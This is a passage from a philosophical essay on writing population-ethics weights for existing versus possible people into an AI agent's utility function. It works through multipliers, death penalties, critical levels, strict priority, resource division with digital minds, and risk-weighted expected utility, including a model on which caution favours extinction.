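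Hard views face a problem with a different gamble. The agent can give Eve a one in three chance of existing with welfare 10, or create her for certain with welfare 9. Most people would accept the second option, and Thomas finds it plausible that either is permissible. But the same three steps turn the choice into one between Adam alone with 10 and Adam, Eve and Cain with 9 each. On a hard view, the agent may not lower Adam's welfare from 10 to 9 to create Eve and Cain, so the agent must also choose the gamble, even though Eve will then probably never exist.

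Narrow views face a version of this problem too. Suppose Eve will exist with welfare 1 if a coin lands heads, unless the agent arranges instead for her to exist with welfare 10 if it lands tails. Choosing the first option seems gratuitous, but a narrow view has to permit it, because the principles make the choice equivalent to the one between Healthy and Unhealthy. Thomas is unsure what to say here. If the agent knew how the coin would land, the Asymmetry would permit either option, and it is hard to see why the agent's ignorance should change that.

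Thomas then gives four complete theories, one for each combination of narrow or wide with soft or hard. Each theory adds up the expected welfare of *necessary* people, who exist under both options, and separately treats that of *contingent* people, who exist under only one. In the soft theories, good new lives can cancel other considerations but never outweigh them, while in the hard theories they can cancel only the badness of other new lives.

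In the choice between S and L, the people in danger exist either way, so necessary people gain 1,000 units from S. Good new lives favour L by an expected 10,000. On the soft theories, the 10,000 can cancel the 1,000 but not outweigh it, so the agent may pick either option. On the hard theories, it can't even cancel the 1,000, so the agent must pick S, even if L promised 10¹⁷ lives. The hard theories therefore protect the agent from a mugger who promises ever more new people, but not from one who offers to save existing people or threatens to create miserable ones. All four theories also favour R over S, because they rank options by expected total welfare when the population is fixed.

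The four theories don't let an agent ignore the far future either. Thomas compares three policies: doing nothing, making present people sacrifice something to remove a risk of extinction, and making them sacrifice the same amount to prevent a "drab" future in which average lives are barely worth living. He assumes that both sacrifices would be worthwhile on the total view, and that the drab future contains enough bad lives to outweigh the sacrifice by present people. None of the theories requires the agent to prevent extinction, and the two hard ones forbid it. All four forbid doing nothing, and the hard ones require the agent to prevent the drab future.

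The statewise principle also applies to the unidentified patient. If the hospital lists residents by name, each has a tiny chance of needing the antivenom, but if it lists them by role, "the next patient" is certain to need it. Both lists describe the same facts, so an agent's choice shouldn't depend on which one its programmer used. The choice is the same under the statewise principle, because one person benefits in each state on either list. Anyone who rejects the principle has to say which way of describing people is right, and Thomas, following work by Mahtani, finds no easy way to do that.

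### Splitting Anna

Thornley's main argument against person-affecting views uses a case in which it is unclear who counts as a new person. Surgeons can divide Anna's brain and put each half into an exact replica of her body. The two people who wake up, Lefty and Righty, share all her psychological features, and her stream of consciousness continues into both. Anna's score covers her life up to the split.

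| Option | Anna | Lefty | Righty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Split | 80 | – | – |
| Split A | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Split B | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Split C | 10 | 60 | 60 |

Suppose first that Lefty and Righty are both extra. A hard view, which is supposed to protect existing people, then forbids Split A because Anna, the only existing person, gets 70 instead of 80. But Split A seems much better for Anna. If only Lefty woke up, Anna would in effect enjoy another 100 units of life, and it is hard to see how Righty's waking up as well could make that worse for her.

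Calling just one of them extra is arbitrary, since the two halves of the brain may be exactly alike.

One compromise is to count Lefty's and Righty's welfare at half weight. Split C then scores 10 + 30 + 30 = 70 and loses to No Split, which scores 80. Thornley argues that Split C is still better for Anna. Split B would be better for her than No Split if only Lefty woke up, since 10 + 90 is more than 80, and Righty's presence doesn't make it worse for her. Split C has more welfare than Split B and shares it more equally. Raising the weight doesn't solve the problem. At a weight of 0.9, a split that gave Anna 10, Lefty 71 and Righty 1 would score 74.8 and lose, although Anna and Lefty together have 81. A similar case exists for any weight below 1.

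The remaining possibility is that neither is extra. But if the view adds up the welfare of people who aren't extra, as most such views do, it favours making happy splittees just as the total view favours making happy people. With enough splittees, it requires the agent to split people with wonderful lives into crowds whose lives are barely worth living. It can also require creating a happy splittee from one person instead of relieving another person's suffering, and defenders of person-affecting views wanted to avoid these results.

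They might blame the adding-up, or the rule that an agent must always do what is best. Thornley seems right to reply that a view that counts everyone equally can drop those rules too, so dropping them gives no reason to discount new people.

A more promising reply is that splitting benefits the person who splits, whereas creating a stranger benefits nobody who already exists. Thornley answers that this is little comfort to the other person, whose suffering goes unrelieved. But the agent is then choosing which of two existing people to help, and every theory has to make uncomfortable choices of that kind. Defenders of person-affecting views can fairly say that the fission cases are easier to accept for the reason those views give, which is that someone who already exists benefits.

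The argument therefore weakens the case for person-affecting views but doesn't show that they are inconsistent. Nobody splits in S, F or L, and a hard view still disagrees with the total view about all three.

Thornley also sketches a shorter argument. Who counts as an extra person can depend on questions of personal identity. If those questions have no true answers, only conventions, then person-affecting views make our obligations depend on a convention. Thornley has some sympathy for this argument but doesn't rely on it. A designer should still worry about it, because the convention would be part of the code.

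### A separate standard for possible people

Nearly every objection so far assumes that a theory must rank all outcomes on one scale that covers both existing and possible people. Some defenders reject that assumption. Their main aim is to do what is best for people who exist or are sure to exist. They accept only minimum duties towards people they might create, such as duties not to create miserable lives and not to create someone badly off when they could easily have created someone much better off.

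Most of us think about parenthood in a similar way. People may decide not to have children, but they owe a good deal to any they have. A prospective parent who could spare a child a serious illness by waiting three months to conceive should probably wait, but few people would insist on a wait of fifteen years.

The approach suggests giving an AI system an objective that covers existing people and a list of constraints on creating new ones. Such a system would choose S over F, avoid Unhealthy when Healthy requires no extra sacrifice, and never need an exchange rate between Nicholas and Vivianne. The approach also leaves the intransitivity visible, since it isn't presented as a ranking of every option.

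Minimum duties have the drawback of leaving many questions unanswered. They work for parents because a couple makes only a few such decisions and lives with the results. But an agent that shapes housing, medicine or energy for decades affects the identities of nearly everyone born afterwards. The rule "don't create someone badly off when you could easily do better" gives little guidance on how much present people should give up for a better future, and someone still has to decide what counts as easy. The agent also still needs a test for who is sure to exist before it can favour them.

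Wide comparativism handles ordinary cases best when deciding who counts as an existing person. It protects next year's child and treats the clinic's child as a full person once the only question is how well to care for her, but it needs a method like beatpath when the agent has three or more options. A designer can test any draft rule on the cases below. "Full" means the person's welfare gets full weight in the comparison, and "reduced" means the existence weight applies if the life is good.

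| Test case | Presentism | Actualism | Necessitarianism | Comparativism | Harm-minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living patient nobody can identify | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Child born next year whatever the agent does | Reduced | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| The 2,000 new people, F against S | Reduced | Full only if the agent picks F | Reduced | Reduced | No harm if never created |
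| Clinic's child, good care against poor care, with no treatment also available | Reduced | Full if the agent funds treatment | Reduced | Full | Full |
| Healthy against Unhealthy, narrow version | Reduced | Full only for the one created | Reduced | Reduced | No harm either way |
| Healthy against Unhealthy, wide version | Does not apply | Full | Full | Full | Full |

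## Ways to write the weight into a utility function

A designer who has settled who counts as existing still has to turn the preference for them into arithmetic. Multiplying by w is the obvious way, but there are at least four others, and each goes wrong in a different place. Some failure is unavoidable. Eckersley describes a theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, which proves that every complete ranking of populations must accept at least one of six unwelcome conclusions. Three of them matter here:

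- The *Repugnant Conclusion*: for any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living is better.
- The *Sadistic Conclusion*: adding a few horribly tortured people can be better than adding many people whose lives are worth living.
- *Extreme Priority*: no number of excellent new lives can make up for one person's falling from a life barely worth living to one slightly worse than nothing.

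Below, E is the expected welfare an option gives existing people, and H is the expected welfare it gives hypothetical people. Each life saved or created still counts as one unit, except in formulas that depend on how good the life is.

### A constant multiplier

The first formula is U = E + wH. S scores 1,000, R scores 2,000, F scores 2,000w and L scores 10,000w, so the ranking depends on w as follows.

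| w | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Between 0 and 0.1 | R, S, L, F |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | R, L, S, F |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | L, R, S, F |
| 0.5 to 1 | L, R, F, S |

R ranks above S and L ranks above F in every row, so w is little help to a designer who simply dislikes long shots.

The multiplier is attractive because it gives every option a single number that people can inspect, and it keeps future people in the calculation. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect most people to reject a strict person-affecting view because it gives us no moral reason to limit climate change for future generations. They think a milder view that gives existing people "some extra weight but not strict dominance" may have wider appeal.

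In *Birth and Death*, the economist Partha Dasgupta presents a theory of this milder kind, which he calls Generation-Relative Utilitarianism. The decision-maker thinks like a prospective parent, who gives less weight to the welfare of a child they might have than to their own welfare or that of their existing children. When Dasgupta applies the theory to a model economy with a limited flow of resources, it recommends a smaller population with a higher standard of living than classical utilitarianism does.

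Critics have called Dasgupta's theory incoherent because it doesn't produce one fixed ranking of states of affairs. Dasgupta replies that this is a problem only for someone who tries to rank them without taking the standpoint of any particular state, since in his theory the ranking depends on that standpoint. A utility function based on the theory therefore needs two inputs, the outcome and a list of the people who exist when the agent evaluates it. The same world in 2100 gets one score with this year's list and another with the list for 2060. This is easy to compute, but the agent's goals will change whenever the list does.

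A fixed weight has a more basic problem. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, argues that views on which extra people count for less face extreme difficulties, and he includes among them views that use a fixed weighting. The difficulty with L is easy to calculate. If L has a probability p of adding N lives, S stays ahead only while

w < 1,000 ÷ (p × N).

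At 10¹² lives the limit is 0.001. Since N has no natural ceiling, no positive w keeps S ahead for every value of N.

A designer could choose a tiny w and hope that N never gets large enough to matter. But at 10⁻⁸, the limit for Thornley's 10¹⁷ lives, a hypothetical person's good 70-year life counts as much as 22 seconds of an existing person's time. The agent would refuse to make someone wait half a minute so that a child could be born and live happily to 70.

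Technology can also make a reasonable weight unreasonable. Eckersley notes that a fixed exchange rate between total and average welfare may look sensible for today's population but leave the average with no practical influence once a much larger population becomes possible. Shulman and Bostrom explain how this could happen quickly. Digital minds, meaning conscious software, could copy themselves as fast as someone could supply the hardware, and might need far less energy than we do. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of digital life. If a month of either life is equally good, an agent with w = 0.1 values giving the energy to the digital minds 12 times as much as giving it to the human. The human gets the energy only if w is below 1/120, or about 0.008, and more efficient hardware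 would lower that threshold further.

The choice of welfare measure can add to the problem. Shulman and Bostrom mention a mind whose only preference is that at least fourteen stars exist. If welfare consists in having one's preferences satisfied, such a mind would score very well while using almost no resources. A multiplier would reduce that score without changing how welfare is measured.

The multiplier also leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. If eight billion existing people each have a welfare of 80 and w = 0.1, the agent would sacrifice all of them to create a little over 6.4 trillion people with a welfare of 1. A designer could make w shrink as N grows, but this would in effect cap the value of the future, which is a form of bounded utility and has its own difficulties.

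### A charge for each death

A designer worried that an agent might kill people and replace them could give new lives full weight but subtract a fixed amount for every death of an existing person. The formula is U = E + H − dD, where D is the expected number of such deaths and d is the amount subtracted for each.

Compared with rescuing nobody, S saves 1,000 people and avoids 1,000 charges, so it is worth 1,000 × (1 + d). R is worth twice that, while F and L stay at 2,000 and 10,000. S overtakes F once d exceeds 1 and L once d exceeds 9. On these four options, a charge of d produces the same ranking as a multiplier of 1 ÷ (1 + d), and it has the same problem with larger futures.

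The penalty for deaths and the multiplier give different results when existing people lose something other than their lives. In Our Sacrifice, people give up nearly all their welfare, but nobody dies early. A multiplier of 0.1 makes the required chance of success ten times as great. The penalty leaves it unchanged, however large d is, so it doesn't stop the agent from making people miserable without killing them.

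Another difficulty is that everyone dies eventually. S delays 1,000 deaths but prevents none, so if D counts deaths at any date, it is the same for all four options. The charges then cancel out and L comes first again. The designer could charge only for early deaths, but would have to define "early". Charging for each year of life lost avoids that problem, but the charge is then nearly an existence weight applied to the years people have left.

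If the penalty of 9 also applies when new people die, each new life adds 1 and its end subtracts 9, so the agent has a strong reason to prevent births. This would matter a great deal in an economy Shulman and Bostrom describe, where companies keep deleting outdated digital minds and replacing them with newer ones. If death is bad in itself, and not just because it cuts life short, this turnover adds a lot of badness for each year lived. Limiting the penalty to people alive when the system starts avoids this result, but leaves a baby born the next day without that protection.

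All of this assumes that the agent incurs the charge for deaths it merely allows. If it incurs the charge only for deaths it causes, the charge is zero for all four options, since none of them kills anyone, and the agent ranks them as the total view does. The charge can still stop the agent from killing people to replace them, if it is large enough. In the earlier example, a living person had 24 satisfied years left and her replacement would have 63, so the charge must exceed 39 satisfied years to prevent the killing. If ten such newcomers could replace her, it must exceed 606.

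Now suppose allowed deaths count as much as caused ones. In Knutsson's organ case, the doctor who kills one patient to save five reduces deaths by four, so the charge favours the killing. The designer could charge separately for caused and allowed deaths, but the size of one charge limits the size of the other. If the charge for an allowed death is 9, which is only enough to bring S level with L, then saving five people is worth 50, and the charge for causing a death must exceed 49 to stop the doctor. If the doctor could save six, it must exceed 59. An agent could also avoid both charges by making everyone infertile, waiting for them to live out their normal lives, and then filling the world with whomever it liked.

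### A critical level

The third approach sets a critical level, c, and values adding a person with welfare u at u − c. If a good life has welfare 80 and c is 60, each new life counts for 20, or a quarter of its welfare. An existing person's 80 counts in full, because that person exists whatever the agent does, so any subtraction for them cancels out of the comparison.

On the scale where saving one existing person counts as 1, S still scores 1,000 and R scores 2,000, while F falls to 500 and L to 2,500. L therefore comes first and F last. S overtakes F once c exceeds 40 and L once c exceeds 72.

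This approach gives existing people an advantage without needing a list of them. The same c applies to everyone, so the score of a world doesn't depend on when the agent calculates it or on which individuals live there. The approach also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. A life with welfare 1 counts as −59, so no number of such lives can outweigh a population of very happy people.

A more formal argument comes from Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995). *Intertemporal Population Ethics* derives a family of critical-level rules from an axiom they call independence of the utilities of the dead. Under this axiom, an agent deciding what to do now shouldn't have to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were. An agent that maximises average welfare does have to, because a new life might raise the average if the Egyptians were miserable and lower it if they were happy. They also show that their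 framework rules out social discounting, which gives welfare less weight the later it occurs, so a designer who accepts their argument can't also give future people less weight for being born late.

How to choose c is less clear. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, in *The structure of critical sets*, warn against confusing it with the level at which a life is neutral for the person living it. A life at 50 can be well worth living and still fall below a critical level of 60. They add that a critical level need not exist or be unique, and may depend on how well off everyone else is. They also cite John Broome's "intuition of neutrality", roughly the idea that adding a person is very often neither good nor bad. A designer could respect that intuition by using a range of levels instead of a single one. If c could be anything from 50 to 70, L beats S and S beats F at every level in the range, but L beats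 R at 50 and loses to it at 70. The range therefore doesn't rank L against R, and the designer has to specify what the agent should do in such cases.

With a single critical level, every life below it counts as a loss, which leads to the Sadistic Conclusion. Suppose the critical level c is 60 and an agent must add either 1,000 people with a welfare of 50 or 50 people in torment at −100. The first group counts as 1,000 × (−10) = −10,000 and the second as 50 × (−160) = −8,000, so the agent adds the people in torment.

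The problem gets worse if the designer also wants c to keep the agent from choosing long shots. If L offers 10¹² lives, S still ranks above L only if c is above 79.92. But then a new life at welfare 79.9, which nobody could tell apart from a life at 80, counts as a loss. The agent would treat a future full of such lives as a catastrophe, and it would sacrifice more to avert a larger one. Even with c at 60, the same thing happens if future lives turn out to average 55.

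### Strict priority

A designer who wants to avoid a weight that eventually fails might give existing people absolute priority. The agent compares options on E first and uses H only to break ties. R then ranks first and S second. L and F tie at zero on E, so H decides between them and L ranks third. The ranking is the same whether L's payoff is ten billion lives or 10¹⁷, so a bigger number can't move L ahead of S.

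The drawback of strict priority is that it implies Extreme Priority. In Thornley's example, a donation to the Nuclear Threat Initiative gives existing people about half an hour of extra life in total. Under strict priority, any other use of the money that gave them 31 minutes would be better, however many future lives the donation could be expected to add. Exact ties hardly ever occur, because almost any two options differ slightly in their expected effect on somebody alive today. The agent would therefore almost never consider H, and would behave as if w were zero.

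No ordinary utility function can represent this rule, because the rule violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's *continuity* condition. Continuity requires that, if an agent prefers x to y and y to z, some gamble between x and z is exactly as good as y. Let x be saving one existing person, y be creating a trillion happy people, and z be doing nothing. Under the rule, any chance of x, however small, is better than y, so no such gamble exists. The designer therefore has to give the agent two scores and specify which to compare first.

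Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that every rule of this type gets into trouble once outcomes are uncertain. ("Lexical" priority works as in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match.) He considers three versions, which carry over to existing people like this:

- Any chance of helping an existing person, however slight, outweighs any benefit to hypothetical people. This is absurdly demanding, because there is nearly always some such chance.
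- Only certain help has priority. Almost nothing is certain, so the priority almost never applies.
- Help has priority once its probability passes some threshold t.

Huemer gives an example against the threshold, which sounds like the most sensible option. Someone with $20,000 can give it to poor people or to two struggling artists, who need $10,000 each. The donor thinks that producing a masterpiece is worth more than any amount of poverty relief if its probability is above t. Each artist's chance of producing one is slightly below t. Each grant is a mistake when considered alone, but together they raise the chance of at least one masterpiece above t, so the donor should make both.

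The same thing can happen with vaccines. Suppose that t is 1% and an agent can fund two research projects, each with an independent 0.9% chance of saving an existing person. A sufficiently large benefit to future people outweighs either project considered alone. But the chance that at least one project saves someone is about 1.8%, so the pair has absolute priority when considered together. The agent's choice therefore depends on whether its planner evaluates the projects together or separately.

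Applying the threshold to the agent's whole plan would remove the dependence on batches. But a long plan contains thousands of decisions, and the chance that at least one affects somebody's survival will pass almost any threshold. Huemer similarly argues that a judge may be confident of each defendant's guilt, but a system that regularly convicts people is virtually certain to punish someone innocent. Defenders of lexical priority have replied with richer models of choice, some of which give outcomes several kinds of utility and ignore very small risks. A designer who used such a model would still have to decide which risks are small enough to ignore.

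### Dividing the resources

Each of the four formulas so far uses a single utility function. The alternative is to use two, one for existing people and one for everyone, and give each a share of the resources.

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with minds that they call *super-beneficiaries*, which are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They compare three policies.

| Policy | Share for humans | Share for super-beneficiaries | Value by the total view | Value from an ordinary human perspective |
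|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | Far below B | Best |
| B | 0% | 100% | Best | Disastrous |
| C | 0.01% | 99.99% | About 99.99% of B | Perhaps over 90% of A |

Policy C does so well for humans because extra wealth matters less to people who already have a lot. Shulman and Bostrom expect advanced technology to increase wealth by many orders of magnitude. If it increased a millionfold, 0.01% of the total would still make the average human 100 times as wealthy as today, assuming the human population stayed the same size.

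A weighted sum can also leave something for humans, but the amount depends on how efficiently the new minds turn resources into welfare. Suppose that human welfare rises with the logarithm of the share r that humans get, and that each unit of resources given to new minds produces k units of welfare. The agent maximises a × ln(r) + w × k × (1 − r), where a measures how much humans gain from resources. The best human share is r = a ÷ (wk), as long as that is less than 1. If the new minds become a thousand times more efficient, the human share falls to a thousandth of what it was. Under a fixed division, the human share doesn't depend on k. It doesn't depend on N either, so nobody can take resources from existing people by promising a larger future.

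The division doesn't rank S, R, F and L, since the agent can pick only one of them. Suppose instead that the agent can split a budget among them, and that half the money buys half the result. With equal shares, half the budget goes to R, the best option under the function for existing people, and half goes to L, the best option under the function for everyone. The agent can then expect to save 1,000 existing people and add 5,000 new ones. S and F get nothing, because both functions are still risk-neutral.

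With the shares in policy C, however, existing people get 0.01% of the budget, which saves an expected 0.2 lives through R. That share would make everyone rich after a millionfold increase in wealth, but it would be scandalously small in a hospital today. The right share depends on how much there is to divide, so a designer can't copy the figure from one setting to another. Some choices, such as whether to risk nuclear war, can't be divided, so the designer needs another way to resolve conflicts between the two functions. Splitting the budget also doesn't stop one function's projects from harming the people the other is supposed to serve.

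Shulman and Bostrom worry more about making the division last. Once the new minds exist, they are existing people too, if they are people at all, and on a simple utilitarian view they should get everything. Familiar policies could also shift resources to them. An equal basic income for every human and digital mind would eventually fall below what a human needs to live. An income distributed according to benefit would buy a year of life for a digital mind instead of a day for a human. If each mind had a vote, the digital majority could change the property laws.

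One solution would be to create a large majority of contented digital minds who want the human share to continue. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to protecting minorities with expensive needs, such as elderly people, white rhinos and the British royal family. They are less sure whether it is acceptable to engineer the minds to agree to this, since many people would object to genetically engineering human children in the same way. They test a rule by asking whether we would accept a similar one for humans. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would probably restrict births, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond. If people could copy themselves before an election, they might have to share one vote with their copies. By this test, it looks defensible to limit the reproduction of digital minds but not to give them less because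 of their origin, since Shulman and Bostrom also favour a principle that minds that differ only in origin have the same moral status.

Even so, dividing resources seems the best of the five approaches when resources are plentiful and divisible. It is the only one that substantially protects existing people without treating enormous numbers of future people as worthless.

### Discounting only the good lives

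A designer who accepts the Asymmetry might apply w only to good new lives. Because bad new lives would still count in full, this seemingly humane adjustment can make the agent prefer a future with no new people.

Suppose that w is 0.01, and that 1% of future lives are as bad as the other 99% are good. Each future person then has an expected value of

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 1 = −0.0001.

The agent would accept a loss to prevent this future, even though 99 out of 100 people in it are glad to be alive. F now scores −0.2 and L scores −1, so the agent would rather do nothing than choose either. With 10¹⁷ future lives, the total comes to −10¹³, and the eight billion people now alive amount to less than a thousandth of that. If killing everyone were the only way to prevent this future, killing them would score higher than letting it happen, because of a weight that was meant to protect existing people.

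The future counts as a loss whenever the share of future lives that are bad, q, is greater than w ÷ (1 + w). The more strongly the designer favours existing people, the fewer bad lives it takes to make the future a loss. The limit is about 9% at w = 0.1 and about 0.1% at w = 0.001, and at w = 0 a single bad life is enough.

Discounting good and bad lives equally avoids this result, since each future person then counts as +0.0098, but it also gives future misery only a hundredth of its full weight. A better fix is to add up all new lives at full weight first and discount the total only if it is positive. In the example, the total is 0.98 per person, which becomes 0.0098. Shulman and Bostrom describe views with a similar structure, on which we have no duty to fill the future with happy beings but must keep its overall welfare above zero. People who hold such views may find it very important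 to create enough happy minds to offset the misery of others, although this does not help those who are miserable.

The repair also requires deciding whether to discount before or after averaging over uncertain outcomes. Suppose a project has an even chance of totaling +100 or −10. If the agent discounts each possible result before averaging, the project scores 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4.5. If it averages first, the total is +45, which is discounted to +0.45. With the first method, the agent rejects many risky futures that look good on balance. With the second, it accepts them but no longer calculates the expected value of a utility function.

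### Signs of failure in testing

An agent that prefers S to L could be using a multiplier of 0.05, a penalty of 19 per death, a critical level of 76, or strict priority. To tell these apart, testers have to change one number at a time and look for the point where the agent's preference reverses.

This applies to trained language models as well as to planners with an explicit formula. Eckersley warns that learning from human feedback doesn't remove the conflicts Arrhenius found, because people reproduce them when they make a series of pairwise choices. If an agent prefers x to y and y to z, testers should therefore also ask it to choose between x and z.

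| Rule | What to change | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Constant multiplier | Increase the lives promised by L tenfold, several times | The agent switches from S to L, at a size proportional to 1 ÷ w |
| Charge for each death | Replace early deaths with severe but non-fatal losses | Existing people lose their protection |
| Charge for each death | Let the agent kill one person to save several | The agent kills once the number saved is large enough |
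| Critical level | Lower the quality of the new lives while keeping them worth living | The agent pays to prevent them, or prefers to create a few people in torment |
| Strict priority | Give one existing person an extra second of life | The second outweighs any number of new lives |
| Strict priority with a threshold | Present two small chances separately, then together | The agent rejects each but accepts the pair |
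| Division of resources | Offer a choice that can't be split | The two functions disagree and the agent has no way to decide |
| Division of resources | Run a simulation in which new minds vastly outnumber humans | The human share shrinks |
| Discount on good lives only | Raise the share of bad lives from 0% to 2%, with w at 0.01 | The agent starts paying to prevent the future at just under 1% |

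## Preferring surer payoffs instead of existing people

Since no existence weight puts S above R, a designer who simply dislikes long shots needs a *certainty preference* instead. This is any rule that favours a surer benefit over a less sure one of equal or somewhat higher expected value. Such a rule ignores who gets the benefit, so it counts against an experimental treatment for living patients as much as against a gamble on people who may never exist.

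### Bending the utility function

The simplest rule of this kind scores each outcome by the square root of the number of people it benefits, and then takes the expected value as usual. Each extra person raises the score, but by less than the person before. F scores √2,000 = 44.7 and S scores √1,000 = 31.6. R scores 0.01 × √200,000 = 4.5, and L scores 0.000001 × √10¹⁰ = 0.1.

So L comes last, as the designer hoped, but R also does badly. R helps only existing people, yet it scores a tenth as much as F, which helps no existing people. A vaccine project with a 10% chance of saving 100,000 living people would score 31.6, the same as S, although it would save ten times as many people on average. S comes first only if the designer also adds an existence weight. At w = 0.4, for example, F drops to 28.3, below S.

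These scores cover only the people the agent's act benefits. A utility function usually describes the whole outcome, so a designer might take the square root of the world's total welfare instead. Suppose 8 billion other people are alive whatever the agent does, and each counts as one unit.

| Option | Square root of people benefited | Expected gain in the square root of total welfare |
|---|---|---|
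| S | 31.6 | 0.0056 |
| R | 4.5 | 0.0112 |
| F | 44.7 | 0.0112 |
| L | 0.1 | 0.0447 |

L now beats S about eightfold, and the ranking is the same as under plain expected value, because a square-root curve bends sharply near zero but is almost straight far from it. An agent that counts only its own beneficiaries starts from zero. With 8 billion people in the background, the curve is so nearly straight over the next 1,000 or 200,000 people that the agent is practically risk-neutral between S and R. Only L is big enough for the curvature to matter. Its ten billion lives would more than double the total, and the curvature reduces their value by a fifth, which turns a tenfold lead over S into an eightfold one.

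The curve affects the comparison less as the designer includes more background welfare in the total. If the total also included 100 billion people who lived in the past, L would beat S by 9.8 to 1.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

Some preferences for certainty don't seem to come from a curved utility function. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) imagines a birdwatcher, Sheila, who gets as much pleasure from her two-hundredth new species as from her first. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she will see 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has, and she thinks the two are equally likely. It seems quite rational for her to choose the 49, even though she would see 50 on average at the second reserve.

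Sheila's choice might only show that she doesn't really value 100 birds at more than twice as much as 49, but this kind of explanation doesn't work for a set of choices that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2024) gives a version with 100 lottery tickets. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If nothing has a utility of zero, the first preference implies that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million). The second implies the opposite, so no utility function fits both.

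The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of *risk-weighted expected utility* allows both preferences. List an option's possible results from worst to best, with utilities u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on. Start with the worst, then add each improvement on it, multiplied by a function of the chance of doing at least that well:

REU = u₁ + r(P₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

Here P₂ is the probability of getting at least u₂, and r is the *risk function*, which describes the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. Buchak's standard example of a cautious agent has r(p) = p², so a 50% chance counts as 25% and a 1% chance counts as 0.01%. Sheila's gamble is then worth 25 birds to her, well below 49.

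On the four test options, this risk function leaves S at 1,000 and F at 2,000, because both are certain. R is worth 0.01² × 200,000 = 20, and L is worth (10⁻⁶)² × 10¹⁰ = 0.01. These are the squares of the square-root scores, so the two rules always rank gambles that offer one prize or nothing in the same order. Both put L first again once it offers more than 2 × 10¹⁵ lives. The rules differ when 8 billion people are added to every outcome. This moves the options to a flatter part of the square-root curve, but it doesn't change the ranking under Buchak's rule, because it raises every option's worst result equally and leaves the improvements over that result unchanged.

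### When caution favours extinction

L's worst result is that nothing happens. A long future could also be terrible, and a cautious agent gives that possibility extra weight. Pettigrew shows how much this can matter, using a model with four possible futures. One unit is a year of extraordinarily happy life.

| Future | Value | Present chance |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
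| Long and mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | nearly 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can support the Happy Future Fund, which lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, or the Quiet End Foundation, which works for a painless end to humanity and raises the chance by the same amount. The chances of the other three futures rise or fall in proportion. Expected value clearly favors the Happy Future Fund. The happy future contributes 10¹⁴ happy years to the expected value and the miserable one subtracts only 10¹², so supporting the fund adds about a billion happy years.

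Suppose the donor has the risk function r(p) = p^1.5, which is milder than p². (With this function, Sheila would choose 36 certain birds over her even chance of 100.) The happy future's weight falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 3 in 100 million, so that future contributes about 3 × 10¹¹. The miserable future's weight rises by half, so that future subtracts 1.5 × 10¹². Misery now outweighs happiness by almost five to one, so the donor should give to the Quiet End Foundation.

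That conclusion applies only to cautious donors. Pettigrew extends it to everyone with a principle adapted from Buchak, who holds that when we choose for another person without knowing their attitude to risk, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is reasonable. Pettigrew's example is a group of eight roped climbers. They agree on how good reaching the summit would be and how bad falling would be, but three are more cautious and would turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader, who must decide for everyone, should turn the group back. He proposes that anyone choosing for a group should combine its members' risk functions into one, with extra weight for the cautious, and apply it to the total good. Since most people are fairly cautious, and future people probably will be too, the combined function may well rank the Quiet End Foundation first.

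Pettigrew expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the total view or with judging acts only by their outcomes. He remains agnostic and doesn't urge anyone to donate. The result survives large changes in the starting chance of extinction, but it is more sensitive to the chance of the miserable future. With the exponent at 1.5, the Happy Future Fund wins again if that chance is below about 1 in 24 million, and few people would claim to know the chance to within a factor of three.

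Still, the model gives designers reason to doubt that caution will protect existing people. The rule favours the Quiet End Foundation, which does nothing for existing people, only because the foundation makes the worst future less likely.

### Respecting people's attitudes to risk

Mogensen objects to the step from cautious individuals to a cautious rule for everyone. In the 2022 working-paper version of *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen gives an example in which Afryea and Beom-seok each have a welfare of 5. A coin flip would leave one of them with 11 and the other with 0. Both have the risk function p², so the flip is worth 0.25 × 11 = 2.75 to each, and both would refuse it. Pettigrew's method applies their shared risk function to their total welfare, which is 10 without the flip and certain to be 11 with it. The method therefore recommends the flip,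 and would do so whatever their attitudes to risk.

If we care about respecting people's attitudes, it seems we should work out what each person's prospects are worth to them before adding up those values. But the flip produces a higher total however the coin lands, so anyone who cares only about good outcomes, and measures them by total welfare, has to accept it. Pettigrew meant his argument to challenge these people, but Mogensen argues that they have no reason to accept a principle of respect.

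In reply, Pettigrew suggested that we owe people a justification only for the risk function we use, not for the choice as a whole. Mogensen finds this unconvincing. Telling Afryea and Beom-seok that we used their own risk function is a poor justification when every other risk function would have given the same answer.

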